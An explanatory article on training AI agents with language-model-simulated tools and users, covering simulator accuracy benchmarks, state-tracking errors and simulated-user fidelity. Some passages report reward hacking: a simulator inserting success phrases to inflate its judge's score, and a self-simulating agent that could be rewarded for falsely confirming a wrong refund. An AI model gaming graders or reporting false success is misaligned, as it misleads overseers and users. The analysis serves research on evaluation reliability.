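Qwen-AgentWorld's prompt can describe the environment's starting state, including the installed software, files, database contents or what is on the screen. One example prompt describes an Ubuntu computer with Python 3.10.12 and 41 GB of free disk space. This gives every attempt the same starting point, but the simulator still has to infer later changes from the conversation. In the training data for tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, rollouts average 29 turns and about 63,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The Qwen team calls state "the bottleneck" because simulation gets worse without a detailed description, and agents then gain less from training.

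DreamGym, the system that Chen and colleagues built, comes closest to keeping an explicit record. After each action, its simulator reasons about the consequences and writes both the next state and the reward:

(next state, reward) = M(history, similar past experiences, task)

M is the language model, and the history includes the latest action. The state is a simplified text version of what the agent can see. For a shopping website, it lists the elements on the page without the HTML. The next step starts from this text, which describes only the visible page. If an account balance isn't on the page, the simulator has to find it in the history or invent it.

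To limit fabricated responses, DreamGym retrieves the most similar past experiences from a store and gives them to the simulator as examples. The store starts with real data and grows as the agent generates new simulated rollouts. These rollouts keep the examples relevant to what the agent is doing, but a mistaken response can enter the store and become an example for later ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that training data doesn't have to be perfectly realistic if it is diverse, informative and "causally grounded", meaning that results follow from the agent's actions. This is plausible for general habits, such as checking a result before continuing, but less convincing for a particular company's rules, because a simulator could consistently apply an incorrect refund rule and the agent would learn it.

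### Training a language model as a simulator

Simia and SimSAT use general-purpose models as they are, but Ren and colleagues trained a small model, the Generalist Tool Model, only to imitate tools. It has 1.5 billion parameters, so it can respond to many calls quickly and with little compute. Its training data covers more than 20,000 tools in 300 fields, from finance to robotics. Ren and colleagues took some of the tool descriptions from existing collections and had a language model write the rest.

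A language model also wrote the calls and responses. Further checks removed examples with faulty formats, contradictory arguments or responses that didn't fit the call. For sequences of calls, the pipeline grouped related tools and passed information from one turn to the next. It also produced four kinds of deliberate error (wrong data types, missing arguments, extra arguments and unsuitable values) so that the small model would learn to return error messages. Because the responses come from a larger model rather than real tools, the Generalist Tool Model learns to produce plausible responses, not necessarily correct ones. That may be enough for practising the format of a call, but it is risky for simulating a medical database or a physics calculation.

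Qwen-AgentWorld was trained on real responses. The Qwen team collected more than 10 million rollouts from its own test systems, public logs and earlier work on agents. The rollouts cover seven domains: tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the simulator reads and writes text descriptions of the screen.

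Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the environment's response to each action and also trained on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Some tools just repeat their input, so the team trained the model on only 5% of the text in those responses. In the second stage, the model learned from 7,094 selected examples to reason about the next state before writing a response. For a failed web request, for instance, it might infer that the server hadn't started because a program was missing.

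The third stage trained the simulator with reinforcement learning. The team picked one response from each of 92,308 rollouts for the simulator to predict. A language-model judge scored the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, code also checked whether the prediction was correct. The team combined the judge's scores and the results of the code checks in a ratio of nine to one.

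The simulator learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the response more accurate. In a training environment, such a phrase could also lead an agent to treat a faulty call as successful. The Qwen team countered the exploit with the code checks and by having the judge require exact matches wherever the real tool's output was predictable. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge.

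### Changing the environment with written instructions

Qwen-AgentWorld's prompt can include an instruction that changes the simulated environment. In the published example for the Ubuntu computer, the instruction specifies only 2 GB of free disk space. A large software package should download but fail to install for lack of space, and later commands should report a full disk. However, the initial state on the same page lists 41 GB of free space, which contradicts the instruction. In an executable environment, the actual disk would determine the free space, regardless of the description.

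For tool-calling tasks, the Qwen team based the simulator's prompts on rollouts in which strong agents had succeeded with real tools. Each prompt summarises the hidden records behind the rollout and specifies the final state that counts as success. It can also require an error at a particular turn, or a response that omits something the agent needs. The simulator therefore receives much more information than Simia's, but this method requires running the real tools first.

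For the search tasks, the team generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented models. An agent can't answer questions about this ranking from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to mistake an invented fact for a real one later.

Code queries the database to find the correct answer, and a language model then writes a matching question. The simulator, which acts as the search engine, has the answer but is instructed to reveal only part of it in each list of results, so the agent has to open pages and search again. The answer key comes from running code, even though every search result is simulated. An agent can still fail unfairly if the simulator generates a page that contradicts the database.

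### Checklist rewards in CM2

CM2 scores each turn with a checklist because it has neither a database nor a single correct answer for each task. GPT-5 wrote the checklists from the original dialogues, at a cost of about 10 cents per dialogue. Each item is a yes-or-no question with explicit conditions for passing. In one dialogue, the payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target. One item is whether the agent proposes a cheaper option instead of writing the caption the user wanted for an affordable van. This item counts for 0.2 of that turn's score, and the agent can earn it only after passing a specific earlier item.

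The item weights in each turn add up to 1, and the rollout's reward is the average of its turn scores. If the agent passes every item in the first of two turns and items with a total weight of 0.6 in the second, it gets 0.8. The user's messages come from the original dialogue, so they can't change in response to what the agent does. If the agent fails an item that the next message depends on, the rollout ends early.

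Answering yes-or-no questions is easier for the judge than giving an overall score, but the questions are based on one recorded way of doing the task, so an agent that finds another good way may fail some of them. The judge is also the same 30-billion-parameter model that writes the simulated responses, so it may overlook the kinds of error it makes itself.

CM2 also tested crediting individual steps. The agent learned faster at first, but training later collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to random judging errors, which affect training more often when every step has its own reward. CM2 therefore keeps the detailed checklists but gives all steps in a rollout the same advantage, as ordinary GRPO does.

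### An agent that writes its own tool responses

*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play both the agent and its tools, without a separate simulator. The model writes a tool call, switches roles to write the response, and then continues as the agent. Xu and colleagues call this world rehearsal. They expect that practice in predicting the results of its actions will help the agent choose better actions.

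The training tasks come from CM2. The model attempts each task four times, and a checklist judge or a program scores each attempt. Every output in an attempt gets the same reward, whether the model wrote it as the agent or as a tool. The advantage is this reward minus the average for outputs in the same role. If four equally long attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the outputs in the successful attempt have an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25.

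Suppose a model acting as the agent tries to refund the wrong order and then, acting as the tool, writes that the refund succeeded. If the judge accepts this, training reinforces both the wrong call and the false confirmation, whereas an accurate error message might have led to a reward of 0. Training in EnvACE can therefore change the tool's responses in ways that make success easier. With Simia, the agent can learn to exploit o4-mini's mistakes but can't change o4-mini itself.

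Other simulators are trained with different rewards. Qwen-AgentWorld is rewarded for predicting real responses. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulator to write tasks and rewards it most when the agent solves about half of them. The agent is scored against a target answer. The simulator gains nothing by making every task easy, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the tasks are realistic.

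Several things may keep EnvACE's responses reasonable. The model starts with general knowledge of how tools behave, and a small penalty discourages it from moving far from its original behaviour. The judge can reject an implausible rollout, and some checklist items may require particular details from the original dialogue. The published prompt for writing tool responses also tells the model to check the call's format, whether the tool is available and whether the arguments are valid, to reuse results from reference calls where possible, and to give no hints. However, that prompt is for a separate procedure, in which the finished agent rehearses a task before carrying it out with real tools. Even if the same rules apply in training, the model has to enforce them on itself.

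None of these safeguards compares a response with what a real tool would return. Xu and colleagues found that EnvACE agents improved on tests with executable tools, so the rehearsed responses were at least useful for training. But those tests measure task completion, and a model can complete more tasks while still writing some false responses. Xu and colleagues describe rehearsed responses as predictions, not verified facts, and recommend keeping real execution and verification in consequential uses such as finance.

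## How accurately language models predict what a tool would do

For each call, a simulated tool has to write the response the real tool would return and work out what the call changes. Language models are much better at writing the response than at working out the changes, so a simulated tool can look more accurate than it is.

### Three kinds of failure

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe three failures of simulated tools: hallucination, logical inconsistency and state drift.

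A hallucination is an invented result that sounds plausible but doesn't follow from the call, the records or the tool's rules. In one test, a call added three sightings to a wildlife database, and the tool's code accepted them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted that it would reject them for invalid latitudes, although one of those was 38.75, which is valid.

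A logical inconsistency is a contradiction between the fields of a single response. For example, a food-delivery cart might list items that total $112.45 but give a subtotal of $102.45. The published example is less clear: a call requests an analysis of one stock, Toyota, and DeepSeek-V3.2 returns a response that reports on two, with a full set of figures for Sony. The response agrees with the predicted changes, so this is really another invented result.

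State drift occurs when a simulated tool loses or alters an earlier change. For example, an agent removes a ribeye from the cart, but five calls later the tool lists it in the cart again.

A program can catch the wrong subtotal from the response alone, but it also needs the earlier responses to catch the ribeye error. An invented rule about latitudes is harder to detect because someone has to know the tool's real rules, and many simulated tools have never had a real version.

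A simulator can also contradict the state supplied in its prompt. In another test, the prompt listed a task as "in progress" and the tool call was meant to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error because the task was supposedly complete already, MiniMax-M2.7 couldn't find the task, and Gemini made up an unfinished task that had to be completed first.

### Predicting one call at a time

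Liu and colleagues wanted to measure prediction separately from memory, so they tested single calls and supplied the full state before each one. They had a GPT-4o-mini agent use the 191 executable environments from EnvScaler and recorded the state before and after every call. From these records they selected 400 calls in 167 environments. The tools had rejected 20 of these calls, 80 had succeeded without changing the state, and 300 had made between one and 12 changes to it.

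Each model received the state s, the call and the tool's code. It had to write the response and list every addition, modification and deletion. A program then applied the listed changes to s and computed two scores:

text score = 1 if the predicted response equals the real response, otherwise 0

state score = 1 if Apply(s, predicted changes) = s′, otherwise 0

Here s′ is the state the code produced. If one field out of 12 is wrong, the state score is 0. The task is still easier than simulation in a system like Simia, where the model has neither a database nor the tool's code.

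The table gives the results for seven models. The main tests had reasoning switched off, and one column shows the repeat with reasoning on.

| Model | State right, no change due (%) | State right, change due (%) | State right, change due, with reasoning (%) | Text right, change due (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 64.3 |
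| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 81.7 |

Every model predicted the state correctly on at least 99% of the calls that change nothing, but a program that always predicted "no changes" would score 100% on these. On calls that do change the state, the models were right only 10% to 23% of the time. Most of the differences between models are negligible. The gap between 23.0% and 22.7%, for example, is a single call.

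Accuracy also depends on how many changes a call makes. Liu and colleagues later built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models on both sets.

| Changes made by the call | Original set: calls | Original set: state right (%) | Larger set: state right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36–72 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28 | 22–39 |
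| 3 | 50 | 24–36 | 0–30 |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30 | 11–19 |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4 | 1–6 |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8 | 3–9 |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28 | 1–9 |

Across all calls with five or more changes in the original set, accuracy was between 3% and 12%. Many of the models' answers to these calls listed no changes.

The number of changes only partly explains which calls the models get wrong. One call blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, and all six models in the published breakdown got it right, because the ten changes follow one pattern. A call that verifies a one-time passcode makes only five changes, but all seven models got it wrong. Those changes affect three different records, and each has to be worked out separately. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 missed the same two changes, which mark the user as verified and record the time of verification. GPT-5.4 listed no changes. Qwen3.5 listed all five but gave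 a time 34 seconds too late, so its state score was 0.

Models are especially likely to overlook records that a tool creates as a side effect, such as the log entry made when someone returns a piece of equipment. In failed calls with three or more changes where the tool should have added something new, the models left it out 68% to 79% of the time.

### Correct responses that hide a wrong state

In the passcode test, six of the seven models wrote exactly the right response, but the simulator's records were wrong. This is the most harmful kind of error, because the response looks like a normal confirmation, and neither the agent nor anyone reading the rollout can detect the error until a later call depends on the missing change.

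It is also common for a model to predict the text exactly but get the state wrong. For calls with three or more changes, Liu and colleagues report that the text was exactly right in 50% to 64% of state failures for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Their detailed tables imply higher shares, at least 61% for Gemini and at least 75% for GLM-5. The published range appears to be a share of all 250 such calls, including those where the state was right.

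Claude and MiniMax made fewer of these hidden errors, mainly because of how they formatted their responses. They often returned only a message, such as "Security not found", without the surrounding structure that marks the call as failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models may be safer simulators, since a monitor could notice the mismatch. But the structure is also missing from many responses where the state is right, so its absence is weak evidence that the state is wrong. With reasoning on, Claude's text accuracy on state-changing calls rose from 12% to 61%.

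The harm from a wrongly predicted state change depends on whether the simulator stores the predicted state. If it does, the error affects every later call that reads the wrong field and any state check that contributes to the reward. Simia stores no state, so it doesn't pass errors on this way, but its simulator can repeat the mistake whenever a later call depends on the earlier change.

### How much of the failure comes from the test

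Exact matching makes some calls impossible to predict correctly, because no model can know the clock time at which a program will run or a record number that the program derives from it. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of the state failures on calls with three or more changes. Without those calls, GPT-5.4's accuracy rises from 19% to about 25%, so clock values explain only a small part of the low accuracy. They may matter more for calls with two changes. For instance, the call that completes a task changes the task's status and records the time, so every model was bound to fail it.

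With reasoning, DeepSeek's accuracy on state-changing calls nearly doubled, to 19%, but no other model gained more than 2.4 percentage points. Reasoning should help a model follow a short program step by step, so the similar scores may partly reflect a limit set by exact matching. That limit must be above 25%, however, because a small simulator that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for the task reached about 27%.

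Some groups in the original set are very small. Only four calls make exactly 12 changes, so one call changes that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. The larger set mostly fixes this problem. Gemini's accuracy there falls from 81% on calls that make one change to 5% on calls that make five, and the 95% intervals (72% to 88%, and about 2% to 10%) are far apart.

The reference answers come from EnvScaler's generated code, and reviewers found bugs in most of those environments. When the code does something odd, a sensible prediction is marked wrong. In the equipment test, four models predicted the same plausible status for the returned item, but the code never uses that status. This was a mistake, because the models had been given the code. For a tool that nobody has built, though, there is no code to match, and their status might be as good as any other.

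Given these objections, the simulated state would be good enough to train on more than 23% of the time. But the missing changes and invented errors would be wrong under any scoring method. Stronger models have been released since these tests and may do better.

### Comparing predictions with real responses

AgentWorldBench, a test from the Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld*, covers real software and accepts approximate answers. The team ran five strong agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, recorded the real environments' responses and selected 2,170 of them across the seven domains that Qwen-AgentWorld simulates. The simulator sees the conversation so far and has to predict the next response, without receiving the environment's current state or the tool's code.

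A language-model judge, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real response and scores the same five qualities as in Qwen-AgentWorld's training:

- format, meaning the right structure for that kind of tool
- factuality, meaning correct file contents, search results and other returned values
- consistency, both within the response and with earlier ones
- realism, meaning behaviour and values typical of the real system
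- quality, meaning completeness without padding

The judge requires an exact match only where the conversation determines the answer, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. It accepts any value in the right format and range for clock times, process numbers, and details the simulator could not have inferred, such as which version of a program was already installed. Qwen3.5's guess in the passcode test would probably have passed.

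The scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the seven domains for some of the models.

| Model | Tool calls | Web search | Command line | Software engineering | Average of all seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 30.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 54.6 |
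| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.3 | 27.6 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

Search was the hardest domain for every model, with a best score of 37.8. A simulator can work out what a command does to a file it has seen, but not what a web page contains. Factuality was the weakest of the five qualities for the same reason. During training, the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5. This was the largest relative gain of any quality, but factuality still scored lowest.

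Although Qwen-AgentWorld was trained with rewards for the qualities being scored, it leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point. The Qwen team also wrote separate tests in which code checks specific requirements, with a language model as a fallback. On these tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.9 and Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 67.1. Two Claude models also scored higher than Qwen-AgentWorld.

Some of those tests directly measure leniency and state drift. One group checks whether the simulator returns an error when the agent does something invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The best model passed 85% of these tests for tool calls and 65% for software engineering. Another group checks whether a response reflects a change made earlier in the conversation. The best model passed 88% of these for tool calls but only 56% for the command line, where one session can alter many files and settings.

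AgentWorldBench gives partial credit for a response, while EnvSimBench gives 1 or 0 and scores the state separately. An AgentWorldBench score of 58.7 therefore doesn't mean that 58.7% of the responses were right, and it isn't comparable with EnvSimBench's percentages. AgentWorldBench also withholds the state and the code, which makes the task harder, but its models had reasoning switched on and its judge ignores unpredictable details. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. The Qwen team tried three judges, which ranked the simulators almost identically, but GPT-5.2 consistently gave the lowest scores and Gemini 3 Flash the highest.

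### High ratings without a correct answer to compare

Developers of simulators often report much higher figures. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes training with tools simulated by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A stronger model read 100 of the resulting rollouts and rated the tool simulation 4.82 out of 5. EnvSimBench also used tools from EnvScaler. In that benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size that was not specifically trained to simulate tools, predicted the right state on about 18% of state-changing calls.

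The two results are compatible because the judge could only assess whether the simulated responses looked right, and most of the hidden errors in EnvSimBench would also look right. The rollouts took place entirely in simulation, so the judge had no real responses for comparison.

Lee and colleagues checked their SimSAT simulator in a similar way, but also scored the difficult calls separately. A judge examined 26,716 simulated responses from 1,000 rollouts and found 96.0% of them valid. Most of those responses didn't depend on any earlier change. For 469 calls that read something an earlier call had changed, 88.7% of the responses were valid, and the rest were invalid or contradicted the history. The sample contained only successful rollouts, and each response had already passed a consistency check when the simulator wrote it. A simulator without those filters would probably do worse.

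### How errors accumulate over a rollout

Many tasks require several changes, and the final records are right only if the simulator handles all of them correctly. If it gets each write right with probability q, the probability of getting all n right is

P = qⁿ

With q = 0.9 and five writes, P is 0.59, so about four rollouts in ten contain at least one wrong change. For 90% of rollouts with 20 writes to be error-free, the simulator needs a q of about 0.995. The same arithmetic applies to other responses. The successful SimSAT rollouts averaged about 27 calls. If each response has a 0.96 chance of being valid, only about a third of those rollouts (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33) would be free of invalid responses.

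The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every write is equally difficult. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more rollouts are free of errors than the formula predicts. Suppose a simulator never errs in half of the tasks and has a q of 0.8 in the other half. The average q is still 0.9, but 66% of rollouts with five writes are free of errors instead of 59%.

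Errors can also cause further errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a small mistake can grow because each prediction becomes part of the context for the next. This makes imperfect rollouts worse, but it doesn't change the chance of a perfect one, because a rollout stops being perfect at its first error.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such errors matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter simulator on recorded rollouts from several text environments. They then had seven agents attempt tasks in the simulator, and replayed the agents' actions in the real environment to see whether they still worked.

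| Environment | Single responses exactly right (%) | Success when acting in the real environment (%) | Success when replaying actions from the simulator (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6 | 45.4 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6 | 99.5 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (an imitation online shop) | 79.1 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

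The estimate qⁿ can be misleading when q comes from exact matching, as it does for TextWorld. With q = 0.706, the estimate for a ten-step game is about 3%, yet actions from the simulator worked almost as well as actions chosen in the real game. Many of the mismatches were probably different wordings of the same state.

WebShop had more exact matches than TextWorld but a much lower ratio. The simulator had to invent search results, and an agent that chose an invented product couldn't buy it in the real shop. A small amount of real data at the right point can prevent most of the later errors. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

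The simulator's accuracy also depends on the agent's behaviour. The simulator had learned from GPT-4o's rollouts and was much less reliable for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio in WebShop was only 0.16. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini taking actions unlike those in the training data. An agent at the start of reinforcement learning is likely to take many such actions.

A wrongly predicted field matters little if no later step uses it, as with most clock times, but far more if it determines what the agent may do next, as with the order status that blocks the thermostat exchange in τ-bench.

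## Simulated users and how often they break their instructions

Even when an environment's tools are all code, a language model usually plays the customer. This simulated user controls what the agent learns about the task and when the conversation ends, so its mistakes can cause a competent agent to fail or make a task easier than its designers intended.

### What a simulated user knows

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the simulated user's prompt into rules that apply to every task and a scenario for the particular task. The scenario gives the customer's reason for getting in touch, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and instructions for the conversation.

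One retail scenario describes a customer called Ivan Hernandez, who wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it, or the whole order if the shop can't cancel a single item. He will cancel the order only if the refund goes to a gift card. He knows his name, customer number and postcode, but not the shop's refund rules. He can't remember his email address, so the agent has to identify him by name and postcode.

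The general rules require the simulated user to write one message at a time, reveal information only when the agent asks for it, and treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. The simulated user ends the conversation with one of three signals, depending on whether it has reached its goal, the agent has transferred it to a human, or the scenario doesn't cover the situation. It sees the agent's messages but not the agent's tool calls.

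The state check is reliable only if the simulated user follows its scenario. The shop refunds a cancelled order to the original payment method, so the agent should leave the order alone unless Ivan paid with a gift card. If the simulated Ivan accepts a refund to his credit card, the agent cancels the order with his consent and gets a reward of 0.

### Users with tools of their own

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, part of the problem is on the customer's phone, which the agent can't operate. The simulated user therefore has 15 tools that read the phone's status and 15 that change it. These tools are code that acts on a second database, which represents the phone.

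In one task, the simulated user plays John Smith, a customer who has no service because his phone is in aeroplane mode and its SIM card is loose. When the agent asks the user to check the connection, it calls a status tool and reports that aeroplane mode is on. At the agent's request, the user turns the mode off, finds still no signal, and reseats the SIM card. The status bar now shows a 5G connection, so the user thanks the agent and ends the conversation. The scorer checks whether the phone has service, so the reward depends on actions that only the user can take.

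Barres and colleagues limit what the user can do with these tools. The user may call a tool only when the agent asks, performs one action at a time, and gets back short, readable results. The user therefore still needs the agent's help to solve the problem.

### Simulated users in training

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu et al., 2025) uses simulated users to produce examples for other models to imitate. A language model first writes a blueprint for each task that contains the customer's instruction, the reference tool calls and the information the agent should provide. Code runs the calls in τ-bench's environments and tests them against the policy. Several language models then vote on whether the calls do what the customer wants.

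After these checks, a simulated user talks to a GPT-4o agent and reveals the details of the blueprint bit by bit. The pipeline runs each task up to three times and keeps the rollouts that end with the right database and information. About 67% of the simulations succeed. The filter checks the agent's results but not the user's behavior, so a conversation in which the user reveals everything at once can still become a training example.

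Over several turns, a simulated user may drift from its instructions or give in to the agent's suggestions. To prevent this, Prabhakar and colleagues have the simulated user write four candidate replies and critique them before choosing one. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, running five trials with the ordinary simulated user and five with the more careful one. With the careful user, average success rose from 62.8% to 67.0%. The agent was the same throughout, so the ordinary user probably caused some of its failures. The standard deviation between trials also fell from about 3.3 to 1.6 percentage points, though five trials are too few to measure variation well.

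A 70-billion-parameter model trained on this data and other tool-use examples solved 56.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the benchmark, because the new data used τ-bench's own tools and policies. However, the model also ranked first on BFCL v3 at the time.

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a simulated user inside the reinforcement-learning loop. GPT-4o plays the customer live while a Qwen3 agent practises τ-bench tasks with the code tools. The agent attempts each task eight times, with up to 30 turns each, and GRPO compares the results. The agent trains only on its own turns, as with Simia's written examples.

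Zhao and colleagues reward the agent only for completing the task. They dropped τ-bench's check on messages because it made correct tool use harder to learn. Without that check, the agent serving Mei Davis could omit the $41.64 from its messages and still get full reward.

The table shows success on τ²-bench before training, after imitation of about 2,000 example rollouts, and after reinforcement learning.

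| Model | Stage | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Untrained | 41.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| 8B | After imitation | 31.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 8B | After reinforcement learning | 49.8 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| 14B | Untrained | 43.1 | 14.8 | 29.9 |
| 14B | After imitation | 53.7 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| 14B | After reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 38.0 | 33.4 |
| 32B | Untrained | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
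| 32B | After imitation | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| 32B | After reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 |

The agents trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in the full τ-bench. τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks are revised versions of the τ-bench tasks, so its telecom tasks are a better test of whether the training carries over to other domains. On telecom, the agents scored only about three points higher than the untrained models. GPT-4.1 simulated the user in these tests, so the gains don't depend entirely on how GPT-4o behaves, although the two models are related.

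### How often people find errors

Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed airline rollouts for each of four ways of prompting τ-bench's simulated user, and attributed only one or two failures in each sample to the user. Barres and colleagues later found many more errors. Two people reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They called a user error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

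| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The first audit covered only the cause of each failure, while the second also counted harmless breaches. But this difference in scope doesn't explain the difference in critical errors. GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of airline tasks in the main tests, so critical errors in 13% of conversations could account for nearly a third of its failures. The two audits used different user models, and the reviewers may also have applied different standards.

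In 30 of the 67 errors in the airline and retail conversations, the simulated user broke the turn-taking rules, and most of these errors did no harm. In another 17, the user invented or misstated a fact. In most of the critical errors, the user left out a condition in the scenario or ended the conversation too soon. In one retail example, the agent asks the customer to confirm a change to an order, as the policy requires. The user says yes and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to make the change. An agent that broke the policy by skipping the confirmation could have passed.

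All eight telecom errors were also early endings, in which the user accepted a transfer to a human and sent the transfer signal before the agent could make the transfer. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports early endings in 63.9% of the 714 trials that its judge flagged for user errors. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes changes to τ²-bench's user prompts in telecom and retail. The telecom version tells the user not to send the transfer signal until the agent has announced the transfer. This removes some undeserved failures, but the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with scores from the standard user.

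### Whether tools keep a user honest

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools. A user that can read the phone's status is less likely to invent it, and a fixed set of actions limits contradictory requests. Sierra also states in its own account of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Agents in Collaborative Real World Scenarios*, that such a user won't invent settings or contradict itself about the network.

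Reviewers found no invented facts in the telecom conversations, which supports this explanation. But the domains also differ in other ways. A telecom customer mainly wants a working phone, while Ivan has a chain of fallback preferences that the model can fail to follow. Giving retail or airline users tools would help separate the two effects, but Barres and colleagues had not tried this. The samples are also small. The gap in total errors is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between three and six critical errors in 50 conversations could easily be.

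More recent audits report low error rates. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which adds a banking domain to the same family of benchmarks, reviewers found critical errors by the simulated user, GPT-5.2, in 4 of 194 rollouts. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 user responses (1.3%) were wrong. That rate is per response, so if errors are independent, about 7% of conversations with six user responses would contain at least one error.

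### Measuring instruction fidelity

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures instruction fidelity, which is how closely a simulated user follows its private instructions, whether or not it resembles a real person. Jain and Sandhu used 375 tasks from four τ²-bench domains, including banking, and varied only the model playing the user, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria for each task, 2,141 in total. Each criterion had to quote the part of the user's instructions it came from, and another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reviewed the criteria before use. Claude then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. The criteria cover four kinds of breach:

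- inventing facts or claiming actions that never happened
- revealing information too early
- abandoning the goal, for example by stopping too soon or accepting an outcome the scenario rules out
- withholding information or skipping an action that the agent requested

The fidelity score for N conversations is

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ, where fᵢ = 1 if the user meets every applicable criterion in conversation i, and 0 otherwise

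A conversation fails if the simulated user breaches even one criterion. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a user that meets 97% of them would score about 0.84 if breaches were independent.

The table shows the agent's mean reward and the user's fidelity, overall and by domain.

| User model | Agent's reward | Fidelity | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.876 |
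| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 0.840 | 0.912 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 | 0.680 | 0.646 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.835 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.800 | 0.868 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.740 | 0.779 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 | 0.580 | 0.717 | 0.773 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the model simulating the user changed. Seven models were compared, and leaving out GPT-5.4-mini halves the range to 0.076. Some of that remaining difference could be chance, because each task was run only once with each user model. The effect was larger in particular domains. In retail, the agent solved 58.8% of the tasks with the worst user model and 88.6% with the best.

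A conversation can earn a high reward even when the simulated user breaks its instructions. Qwen3.6-35B produced nearly the same reward as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had much lower fidelity. Across all seven simulated users, 24.4% of successful conversations contained a breach. Judging by the published totals, about two thirds of those conversations were in telecom. Outside telecom, about 13% of successful conversations contained a breach.

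Every user model also had its lowest fidelity in telecom, even though Barres and colleagues' audit found the fewest errors there. The likely reason is early disclosure. τ²-bench's prompt already had a rule against it, but the earlier reviewers didn't include it in their list of error types.

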